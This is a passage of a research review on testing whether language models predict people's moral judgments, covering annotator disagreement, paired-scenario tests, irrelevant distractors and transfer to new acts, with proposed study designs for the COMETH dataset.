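Predicting disagreement directly may be easier than predicting each annotator's labels and checking whether they differ. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried both methods to flag arguments whose underlying values four annotators would interpret differently. Models trained to predict disagreement directly reached an F1 score of up to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The indirect method scored only 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers balanced the data for the direct method but could not for the indirect one, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a system that only has to decide when to abstain probably doesn't need a model of every annotator.

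### Disagreement as information and as noise

Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, models should be trained to predict the distribution of their answers, rather than treating it as a noisy estimate of one true label. In the experiment with money offers, people differed from one another consistently, which supports this view. But some disagreement is noise. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 183 of 1,410 participants (13%) failed an attention check. A soft-label model trained on everyone's answers would also learn from the careless ones, and so overestimate moral disagreement.

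Asking the same people again helps to separate the two. Let $s_i$ be the probability that person $i$ blames an act on a given occasion, and $m$ the average over all people. For a yes-or-no judgment, the total variance in the answers is

$$m(1-m) = \text{Var}(s_i) + \text{E}[s_i(1-s_i)].$$

The first term on the right comes from differences between people, and the second from each person's own inconsistency. The second term is zero if half of people always blame an act and half never do, while the first term is zero if everyone answers at random. A single survey would give a 50/50 split in both cases.

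Data from Boerstler and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency. As calculated earlier, one person's two answers to a controversial kidney question differ about 19% of the time. If such a question divided people evenly, two different people would disagree 50% of the time. About two fifths of the disagreement (0.19/0.50) would then come from inconsistency within individuals and three fifths from differences between them. The share from differences between people would be smaller for questions that divide them less evenly.

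People can also be inconsistent because they change their minds, not just because of noise. Keswani and colleagues trained models on participants' answers from one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 least stable people, prediction errors increased with time in three of the four comparisons. Random slips would be equally common a day or a week later, so the increase suggests that some of these people's standards had changed, although growing fatigue could have the same effect.

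Stable differences between people don't always reflect different values, because two people may use "neutral" differently or imagine different facts. Repeating ten of COMETH's scenarios for each participant a week later would measure how often people change their answers, and would add 1,010 answers, a fifth of the original number. Attention checks would identify some careless answers. Asking participants what they assumed would show how much of the disagreement was about facts.

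## Testing whether predictions change when the situation changes

A predictor can match many verdicts in a collection while ignoring the circumstances, for example by giving every theft the same label. A paired test checks for this. Researchers write two versions of a scenario that differ in one respect, then collect people's ratings and the model's ratings of both. If people's average ratings of pair $i$ are $h_i$ before the change and $h_i'$ after it, and the model's are $m_i$ and $m_i'$, the test compares the two shifts

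$$\Delta h_i = h_i' - h_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta m_i = m_i' - m_i.$$

When the situation changes, a good predictor's rating of an act changes in the same direction as people's ratings and by about as much, and stays the same when theirs do. A test needs pairs of scenarios that people rate differently and pairs that they rate the same, because a model that gives each act one fixed rating would do perfectly on the second kind. Constant errors, such as rating everything one point too harshly, cancel out because the test compares changes in ratings.

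COMETH's variants of an act usually differ in several ways at once, so they can't serve as pairs. In the main paired tests so far, researchers prompted language models directly.

### The correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that language models judge as people do, though it did not use a paired test. The study showed a GPT-3.5 model 16 rated examples, then had it rate 464 scenarios from five published psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, and a check for memorised scenarios found no sign that the model was simply repeating them.

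Dillion and her co-authors cautioned that this result was just one anecdote. They suggested that moral judgments may be easy to predict when they depend on obvious features, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim, and that models would do worse when intuitions conflict. In their own data, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

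### Changing a word or a letter

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed the wording of each one slightly, in a way that altered its meaning. The study randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models received the same instructions, along with some rated examples: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned on psychological experiments.

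The table shows average ratings for eight of the 30 pairs.

| Original → changed version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
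| Looking for a lost briefcase's owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |
| Driving an hour → a second out of the way for a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

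People's ratings shifted by an average of 2.20 points, ignoring direction, between the original scenarios and the changed versions. The average shift was 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' ratings of the original scenarios correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. For the changed versions, the correlations were 0.64 for Llama, 0.61 for Centaur, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.46 for GPT-3.5.

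Calculations that use the published averages, but do not appear in the paper, suggest that the high correlations on the original acts meant very little. People rated 16 of the 30 original acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad. The good acts averaged 2.99 and the bad ones −2.75. A rule that gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would correlate with people's ratings at 0.99, matching the best models, even though it would score a kind act and a heroic one the same.

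A useful baseline for the changed versions is to ignore the change and repeat people's ratings of the originals. Those ratings correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the changed versions, so this baseline does as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than GPT-3.5. Llama and Centaur did somewhat better than the baseline, though with 30 pairs the difference could be chance.

GPT-4o-mini's few shifts were also only weakly related to the size of people's shifts. Its average shift was 0.31 points, or 14% of people's average of 2.20, counting shifts in the same direction as people's as positive and shifts in the opposite direction as negative. These signed shifts had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the size of people's shifts. GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved a lot for rats and for class notes, but hardly at all for convicted prisoners, where people's ratings moved by almost four points.

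The evidence against the two Llama-based models is weaker. Their ratings of the original and changed versions correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Schröder and colleagues also fitted lines that predict the changed ratings from the original ones. Separate lines for people and for the model fitted significantly better than a shared line, both for Llama (p = 0.007) and for Centaur (p = 0.003). Centaur behaved much like plain Llama, so its fine-tuning seems to have made almost no difference here.

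### Strange scenarios and old models

Some of the changed scenarios are bizarre. One person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, another offers to help a neighbour paint his dog, and a third stops his wife from interacting with aliens. Another scenario involves an elderly mosquito. A model trained on text with many typing errors might reasonably treat "shave" as a misspelling of "shame". The instructions warned that surprising words were not errors, but few real users of a moral predictor would ask about scenarios this strange.

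The oddness also affected people's ratings. The average distance of their ratings from zero fell from 2.88 on the originals to 1.11 on the changed versions, and the typical standard deviation among raters rose from 1.58 to 2.23. Some people probably chose a middling answer because they were puzzled. In all 30 pairs, people's average rating moved toward the opposite side of the scale. A rule that rated every changed scenario 0 would have been off by only 1.11 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini was off by 2.78. Part of its error came from giving confident ratings to texts that confused people, which matters less than misreading an ordinary case.

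But GPT-4o-mini also misread ordinary cases, such as running a marathon course to win, or paying off debts before buying food for one's children. People's average rating for paying debts before buying food for one's children was 2.88 points lower than for paying them before buying things for oneself, while GPT-4o-mini's was 0.11 points higher. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise according to the similarity of the text rather than its meaning. That fits GPT-4o-mini's results fairly well, but it fits the rats example less well, because replacing "stray cats" changed the model's rating by more than two points.

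The bigger limitation is the age of the models. None was among the strongest even in 2025, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. A current frontier model would very probably notice the difference between "shame" and "shave", but it is less certain that its ratings would match people's. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also made it worse at imitating people, and more so with each new generation. Newer models may therefore read more accurately without imitating people better. Ohio State University reports a related problem with two older models, which rated good and neutral acts more favourably than people did and bad acts more harshly. A model that does this could understand a change perfectly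 and still exaggerate its effect.

### Family, suffering and consequences

Sauter and Schirmer ran a paired test with more ordinary changes. They took ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas in which exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each, and checked the variations by hand. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The first variation adds that his death could prevent further killings and crimes, the second describes the hostages' terrified screams, and the third makes the hostages your own family. The dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 269 variations about consequences, 138 about suffering and 178 about relationships.

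The study tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the two actions in both orders. The shift is the share of answers in which the model chose to break the rule after the change, minus the share before it. It was positive for nearly every model and usually between 5 and 15 percentage points. Models that rarely chose to break rules in the plain versions shifted about as much as those that often did.

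On average, the models' predictions shifted most when the text stated the consequences, less for suffering, and least for relationships. The order was reversed for the 132 people surveyed. Their judgments shifted by 8 to 12 points, most for relationships and least for consequences. This contrast is plausible, but the evidence for the order in people is weak. The 95% intervals run from 5 to 19 points for relationships, 4 to 18 for suffering and 4 to 13 for consequences, so the true order could easily be different. People also judged only 20 of the dilemmas, while the models' averages come from the whole dataset. And participants were told to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer suggest may have reduced the influence of stated consequences.

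A model whose average shift is about right can still shift in the wrong cases. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, stating the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's choices moderately, but some models went from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to stand down while civilians were at risk, all three variations had large effects on people and almost none on the models. Describing a dying patient's agony made people more willing to assist the death, but most models' answers did not change, possibly because safety training had fixed them. Models also often shifted in cases that people considered settled.

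### Does agreement on the plain version carry over?

Sauter and Schirmer measured two kinds of agreement between the model and people on the 20 dilemmas. For the plain versions, they classed people's responses to each dilemma as mostly breaking the rule, mostly keeping it or close to evenly split, did the same for the model's, and counted how often the two classes matched. For the shifts in response when a dilemma changed, they calculated a rank correlation between people's shifts and the model's, which is high if the model shifted most on the same dilemmas as people did.

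| Model | Same class on plain version | Consequences | Suffering | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

They conclude that the two kinds of agreement are largely independent, and cite OpenHermes, a small open model that did badly on the plain versions but had some of the highest shift correlations. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern.

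Agreement on the plain versions does seem to be a rough guide to agreement on the shifts, so "largely detached" goes too far. Across all 22 models, the correlation between agreement on the plain versions and the average of each model's three shift correlations is about 0.6. (This calculation uses the paper's full table and is not in the paper.) GPT-4o-mini had the best agreement on the plain versions and the second-best average on the shifts. The figure of 0.6 is uncertain, because many of the models are related and all of them judged the same 20 dilemmas.

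The shift correlations are low overall, averaging about 0.17, and much of that may be due to noise in the survey. Each participant saw one of the four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. If 60% of people would break the rule before a change and 70% after it, the standard error of the measured shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4 + 0.7\times0.3}{33}} \approx 0.12,$$

or 12 points, which is as large as the average shift itself. The published effect sizes imply that the measured shifts varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 11 points for consequences, 15 for suffering and 16 for relationships. For consequences, chance alone could produce nearly all of that variation. Even a model that knew the true shifts could then have had a correlation near zero. The survey is good evidence that context matters to people on average, but it is too small to show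 which models predict where it matters most.

Sauter and Schirmer could also adjust how strongly one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reacted to context. They calculated the average difference between its internal activations for the plain and changed versions, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model was answering. Subtracting enough of it removed the shifts and adding it increased them, though scores on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. This method could correct a model that reacts too weakly or too strongly to everything, but it would not by itself correct one that reacts to the wrong dilemmas.

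Changing one circumstance at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one circumstance depends on another. For example, being a parent may excuse someone for stealing medicine for their child but not for stealing a phone. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a comparison of 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions and often exaggerated effect sizes. Testing an interaction between two circumstances takes four versions of each scenario instead of two.

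### Changes that should not matter

Contextual MoralChoice has no pairs with a morally irrelevant change, so a model could do well on it by becoming more willing to break rules whenever the text gets longer. Other studies have tested irrelevant changes separately.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated passages before moral scenarios. The passages were pleasant (for example, a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). Each scenario began with "Later" to separate it from the passage. In the easy cases from the MoralChoice dataset, where one action is plainly better, unpleasant passages reduced one model's probability of choosing the rule-following action by over 30 percentage points on average.

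That model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the comparison was with no passage. Every kind of passage, including the pleasant ones, made it break more rules. The largest average effect of an unpleasant passage compared with a neutral one was about 10 points. Most of the 30 points therefore seem to come from adding any text, which is a failure of robustness but not evidence that bad smells in particular affect a model's verdicts. The effects on GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, were mostly not significant.

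Smaller models were also affected when they judged other people's acts, which is closer to COMETH's task. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank, unpleasant passages raised the probability of "It's wrong" by more than 15 points compared with neutral passages. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen predicted what the user would do instead of choosing what was right, reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood because of the earlier experience.

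Real dilemmas contain many more details that could distract a model. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Scruples also used, and asked four large models who was at fault. They also ran the original posts three times to measure how much the verdicts varied without any rewriting.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
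|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Added persuasion, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Different narration (first or third person, without the forum's language) | 24.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

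Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than running the same text again did. Without the repeated runs, this would have looked like sensitivity to irrelevant details. The effect of narration was much larger than this noise, although the models were judging the same conflict.

The last three rows are not fully comparable with the others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested prompt formats on a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The sample therefore had an unusually large share of cases whose verdicts change easily, which probably exaggerates the effect of format relative to narration. The 55% also includes some classification errors, because another model translated free-form advice into a verdict. Two people who did this for 100 responses agreed on only 66% of them. Still,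 the format clearly matters. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% with the standard prompt to 9.2% without instructions, when the models mostly gave supportive advice.

Some of the persuasion backfired. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A human reader might well do the same, since the new ending makes him seem less considerate.

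Neither study asked people to judge the altered versions, so the researchers assumed that the changes should not matter. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them, but this did not test whether people's verdicts were unchanged too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which people became more helpful around the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful around lawnmower noise. If irrelevant circumstances also affect people's moral judgments, a perfect predictor of those judgments would have to reflect that effect, although a system meant to give good advice should not.

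### A design for a paired test

The following design is a proposal based on the weaknesses and published figures of these studies. It uses 100 base scenarios and two altered versions of each, one changing a circumstance that should affect the moral judgment and one changing something that should not. This makes 300 texts, the same number as in COMETH.

Half of the relevant changes should make the act seem better and half should make it seem worse. In the rewording study, the relevant changes all moved people's ratings toward the middle or past it, and a model could exploit that pattern with a crude rule. The relevant and irrelevant edits should also be about equally long, because otherwise a model might seem to react to moral content when it is reacting to the amount of new text. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses moral pairs such as lying to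 save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face, but the edits in its added non-moral pairs averaged 7.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 4.2 in the moral pairs.

Sixty people rate each version from −4 to +4. That takes 18,000 ratings, or 360 people who each rate 50 scenarios, about as many people as in the rewording study. Each person gets a separate random selection and never sees two versions of the same base. With the standard deviations from that study, about 1.6 and 2.2, the standard error of a measured shift is

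$$\sqrt{\frac{1.6^2 + 2.2^2}{60}} \approx 0.35.$$

With 17 raters per version, as in COMETH, it would be 0.66, which is too large to detect shifts of about one point in single pairs.

Using more pairs gives a more precise estimate of a model's overall performance. If shifts in people's judgments and in the model's predictions correlate at 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71 with 100 pairs and from about 0.21 to 0.82 with 20.

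A correlation ignores whether the model's shifts are too large or too small, so a better main score for the relevant changes is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta m_i - \Delta h_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta h_i)^2}.$$

The score is 1 if every predicted shift matches the human one, 0 for a predictor whose ratings never change, and negative for one that does worse. In the rewording study, GPT-4o-mini scores 1 − 148.4/178.7 ≈ 0.17. The rule that rates every changed scenario 0 would score 0.71 on the same pairs, so the test must include changes in both directions.

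Noise in the ratings lowers the best possible score. If the true shifts are typically one point, a perfect predictor would score about 0.89 (1 − 0.12/1.12) with 60 raters per version and about 0.70 with 17. Researchers should report this maximum next to the predictor's score.

The irrelevant changes need a separate score. The model's average shift on these pairs, ignoring direction, should be no larger than the difference between two runs on identical text. People's ratings help check whether the researchers were right to call a change irrelevant. If a supposedly irrelevant change shifts people's average rating by more than 0.7 points, or two standard errors, it may have mattered. However, about five in 100 irrelevant changes would exceed this threshold by chance.

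Every model should answer both versions in the same format, and then in several other formats, because moving the instructions can change a verdict as often as changing the narrator does. For COMETH, people would answer blame, neutral or support, coded −1, 0 and 1 as in its survey. COMETH's final label is too coarse for this comparison, so for each version testers could multiply the average rating in each moral context by the probability that COMETH assigns to that context, add the results, and compare the two totals.

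## Testing transfer to new actions, sources and populations

A predictor might learn exactly how circumstances change people's judgments of a theft but still fail to predict how they judge a broken promise. Filters and advisers will also have to handle new writers' texts and users from other countries. The table lists six kinds of test, roughly from easiest to hardest, with examples based on COMETH.

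| Test cases | Example |
|---|---|
| Random held-out scenarios | Two of the 50 thefts, after training on the other 48 |
| A new context for a known act | All thefts during disasters, after training on the other thefts |
| A new core action | Thefts, after training on euthanasia, killing, lies and protest |
| Another dataset | Forum anecdotes about theft, after training on COMETH's short scenarios |
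| Other raters | Japanese judgments of the same thefts, after training on mostly French and Spanish ones |
| Choosing an act | Whether someone would steal, after training on judgments of thieves |

The order is approximate, since another dataset that shares many acts with the training data could be easier to predict than a new core action. COMETH's published scores cover only randomly held-out scenarios.

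### Unseen scenarios from the same collection

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) reports that a language model can learn a moral framework and apply it "out-of-distribution". They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three separate runs, rewarding utilitarian choices in one, deontological choices (those that put duties first) in another, and the choices of a person of good character in the third. The scenarios were ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, the dataset that also supplied COMETH's scenarios. They kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three frameworks disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

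An and Du call their test "out of distribution", but they require only that no scenario appear in both the training and test sets. The scenarios in both sets share the same format, and one language model wrote most of them, so this is a test on random held-out scenarios rather than of the transfer that the term usually implies.

The target labels also came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned through each scenario under each framework and picked an action. The results therefore show how well Qwen learned to imitate Claude's idea of a utilitarian, not how people judge.

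During training, Qwen gained 3 points for choosing the labelled action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also gain up to 2 points for using words associated with the framework. Its utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and its deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score started at 0.586 and never improved. These scores are not shares of scenarios. If $s_f$ is the raw agreement with framework $f$, the published score is

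$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}},$$

and a small $\tau$ magnifies differences. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, scores of 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology would require a gap of only $0.1 \times \ln(0.964/0.014) \approx 0.42$ in raw agreement. An and Du also report the best score that each run reached on the test scenarios. The deontological run peaked halfway through training and then declined, so its final score was lower.

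Part of the improvement could come from a habit of choosing the second option. In the evaluation data, Claude's utilitarian choice was the first option 58.5% of the time and its deontological choice 74.7%. The frameworks agree on about three quarters of all scenarios (509 of 680). If that also holds for the evaluation data, then in the scenarios where they disagree, the utilitarian label must be the second option and the deontological label the first at least 64% of the time. (This calculation is not in the paper.) If the options always appeared in the same order, a model that had only learned to answer "B" would look fairly utilitarian. Testing each scenario in both orders would rule this out.

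### A new context, and a new act

For new contexts, the best evidence is still Delphi's 88.7% on simple acts with added circumstances. Researchers could run a stricter test on COMETH's data by removing every theft that shares some circumstance, such as a disaster, and predicting judgments of those thefts from the remaining data. Removing one of COMETH's moral contexts would be a different test, because ratings define those contexts. COMETH can assign scenarios only to contexts it has already formed, so it would put every removed scenario in the wrong context, though it might still predict many labels correctly.

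COMETH needs new ratings to predict judgments of a new kind of act, because it learns contexts and features separately for each core action. It would have no contexts for a broken promise, for example. K-means would still assign the broken promise to the nearest of the six existing groups, perhaps one of the groups of lies, and COMETH would then base its prediction on features that describe lies.

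Adding a core action in the same way would take 50 new scenarios and about 840 answers (5,050/6). COMETH uses three of Gert's ten moral rules, so two core actions for each of the other seven would take about 11,800 answers. A research group could collect that many, but running a survey for every unfamiliar act would be too slow for a filter. Morlat and colleagues suggest active learning, which would collect answers only for cases where the system is uncertain or people disagree. This would take fewer answers, but still some for each new act.

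### Whether a model needs a similar example

A fine-tuned language model does not have a separate component for each act, so it can at least try to judge a new one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that it will succeed mainly when its training data include a similar example. Language models learn what words mean from the words that appear around them, but descriptions of acts that violate the same norm may have few words in common. In one dataset, kicking a child out of his birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both count as violations of authority.

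Liu and colleagues first trained BERT on 7,500 examples to identify the moral foundation (such as care, fairness or authority) behind a situation or a rule of thumb. For the rules of thumb, BERT soon got nearly 100% of the training examples right, but did much worse on new ones. The gap was far smaller when it classified sentences as positive or negative. They then increased the training data from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on sentiment approached 100%, while accuracy on moral foundations improved slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other.

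A lack of similar examples would explain this plateau, but so would a low noise ceiling, if annotators often disagree about which foundation a situation involves.

The third experiment used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned to write verdicts. For each test situation, they did the following.

1. They drew a random sample of training situations.
2. They scored each one by multiplying two numbers: the similarity between the model's internal representations of the training and test situations, and the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict on the training situation.
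3. They calculated how likely the model was to give that same verdict to the test situation.
4. They checked whether this likelihood was higher, on average, for the half of the sample with the higher scores.

It was higher for 97 to 99.8% of test situations, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. But the method itself produces some of this association. A common verdict such as "it's wrong" is likely for almost any situation, which raises both the score in step 2 and the likelihood in step 3 even if similarity plays no role. A network's output also depends on its internal representations in every task, moral or not. A more direct test would compare accuracy on test situations with and without a close match in the training data. The argument is plausible, but these experiments don't establish that models fail when no similar example exists.

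### Writing out the steps

*Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, proposes a remedy. A model learns to write four steps before its verdict: the action a text mentions, the likely consequence, the moral foundations involved, and whether the text expresses approval. If a chatbot's reply encourages war, for example, the steps could lead from the encouragement to civilian deaths, to a violation of care, and then to the approval expressed in the reply. A DeepSeek model wrote the training explanations after seeing the correct verdicts.

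Three small models trained this way chose correctly among "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" 69 to 77% of the time. Models trained to give the verdict directly were right 15 to 50% of the time. Random guessing would get 33%, so some of these models had probably failed to learn the task or the answer format, which makes them a poor baseline. Models that learned from ordinary step-by-step explanations reached 63 to 67%, so the four steps seem to add about 5 to 13 percentage points.

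This is a useful gain, but the test again used held-out cases from the same collection, the Moral Integrity Corpus. The researchers also kept only the 26% of cases on which all annotators agreed. Questions about consequences and moral foundations apply to almost any act, so the steps might help with new acts, but the study didn't test this.

### Similarity as people see it

Relying on similar examples is less of a problem if the system judges the similarity of acts as people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each act from 0 to 100 and the similarity of each pair. A simple learner received feedback on 25 of the acts, then had to choose among the other 25.

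In the version that Wynn and her co-authors analysed mathematically, the learner predicts the ratings of new acts as

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\text{new}} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{known}},$$

where $K$ contains the similarities among known acts and $K_*$ those between known and new acts. Suppose the learner knows that people rate stealing candy 20 and returning a lost wallet 90, which are 30 below and 40 above the midpoint. If these two acts are unrelated to each other, $K^{-1}$ has no effect. A new act, keeping a wallet one has found, might have a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.1 to returning. The prediction is then 50 − 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 30. A system that notices mainly the shared word "wallet" might use 0.3 and 0.6 instead, and predict 50 − 9 + 24 = 65. (The numbers are invented.)

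The similarities came from 20 language models. The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the learner's choices, both for acts it had received feedback on and for unseen ones. Errors in $K_*$ worsened the choices more than errors in $K$, as the theory predicted. The result for unseen acts also held for other values, such as honesty and fairness, but not for how difficult an act was, perhaps because difficulty depends on who performs the act.

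This is some of the closest published evidence on new acts. But all 50 acts came from one part of the ETHICS benchmark, the raters were all from the United States, and the descriptions had hardly any context. The comparison between language models is also correlational, so models with human-like similarities may have had other advantages.

### Adding up the parts

A predictor could also judge a new act by combining features it has already learned, such as harm, need and consent. This works only if moral judgments combine in a regular way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested a related question on ten recent language models. The models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, first when each person had done one of 229 acts, then when each had done two acts, in 160 combinations. The researchers used these choices to calculate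 Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength used in chess.

Adding the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people who had done both. The main exception concerned extreme acts. Someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong rated 35 points higher than someone with two minor virtues, although the sums were almost equal. Elo differences convert to expected win rates, so this advantage is fairly small:

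$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-35/400}} \approx 0.55.$$

In five comparisons of this kind, all ten models favoured the same person, but 25 human participants agreed with them in 62.4% of choices (95% interval 49 to 76%). When one person had a much higher sum, people agreed with the models 91.2% of the time.

Adding up the parts therefore looks like a reasonable first approximation, at least for how language models judge a person who has done two separate things. The circumstances of a single act probably interact more. For example, consent can make taking someone's property entirely acceptable, but it doesn't have a comparable effect on most lies.

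### Leaving out one of COMETH's actions

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained on ratings of several core actions in varied circumstances can predict ratings of a different core action. COMETH's 300 scenarios are enough for a first attempt. The following design is a proposal.

1. Researchers choose about ten general features before looking at the ratings. These should include whether the affected person consented, whether someone was in urgent need, who benefited, how serious the harm was and whether a milder option existed.
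2. A language model marks each feature as "yes", "no" or "not stated" for all 300 scenarios, without access to the ratings. Two people check a sample of the marks.
3. A simple model learns one weight per feature from the 250 scenarios about five core actions. It predicts the average rating of scenario $i$, with blame coded as −1 and support as 1:
$$\hat{r}_i = b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}.$$
4. The model predicts the 50 scenarios about the sixth action. The researchers repeat this with each action left out in turn.

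COMETH's core actions come in pairs that break the same rule, so a model trained on judgments of self-interested lies should predict judgments of supportive lies well. A stricter test would leave both kinds of lie, both kinds of killing or both kinds of lawbreaking out of training.

Researchers can also use the survey to test predictions on new raters. Each of its six groups judged separate scenarios about all six actions, so researchers could train a model on five groups' ratings of five actions and test it on the sixth group's ratings of the sixth action. Testing every combination takes 36 rounds, each with about 208 training scenarios and eight or nine test scenarios.

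The correlation between predicted and actual average ratings within the left-out action would be a better main score for this test than the alignment rate. A predictor that ignores the circumstances can do well on the alignment rate, but the correlation is high only if the predictor can tell the better-judged cases from the worse-judged ones. With 50 scenarios, the standard error of a correlation under chance is about $1/\sqrt{49} \approx 0.14$. For the average of six correlations it is about 0.06, so an average above roughly 0.11 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

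To count as transfer, the predictions should also beat two baselines. The first copies the rating of the training scenario with the most similar embedding, which tests whether the features predict ratings better than similar wording alone does. The second is the same language model, prompted directly for a verdict without any ratings. If this baseline does as well, training on the ratings of the other five actions has not improved the predictions. Success would be substantial if the correlation for the sixth action were at least half of what the same model achieves when its training data include that action. Half is arbitrary, but researchers should set some threshold in advance.

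Panels of 17 raters are large enough for this. If individual ratings of a scenario have a standard deviation of 0.8, the panel's average has a standard error of 0.19. If the true averages vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.4, perfect predictions of them would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.16/(0.16+0.038)} \approx 0.90$ with the panel averages.

A failure on thefts would count more heavily against transfer than a failure on self-interested lies, because thefts vary in need, victim and beneficiary. Who benefits varies little among self-interested lies, so that feature can't explain why people judge some of them more harshly. The model might also rank cases of euthanasia correctly but predict harsher judgments than people give for all of them. Collecting about 85 answers across five of these scenarios would allow a rough correction.

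### Another dataset

Testing on a new dataset changes the writers, the length of the texts and often the labels. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) applied a model trained on commonsense judgments from ETHICS to actions in text adventure games, without further training. Given one immoral action and one acceptable one, the model rated the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the utility part of ETHICS scored 59.4%. Current models would very probably do better, but the difference between these two shows that the choice of training judgments affects how well a model transfers.

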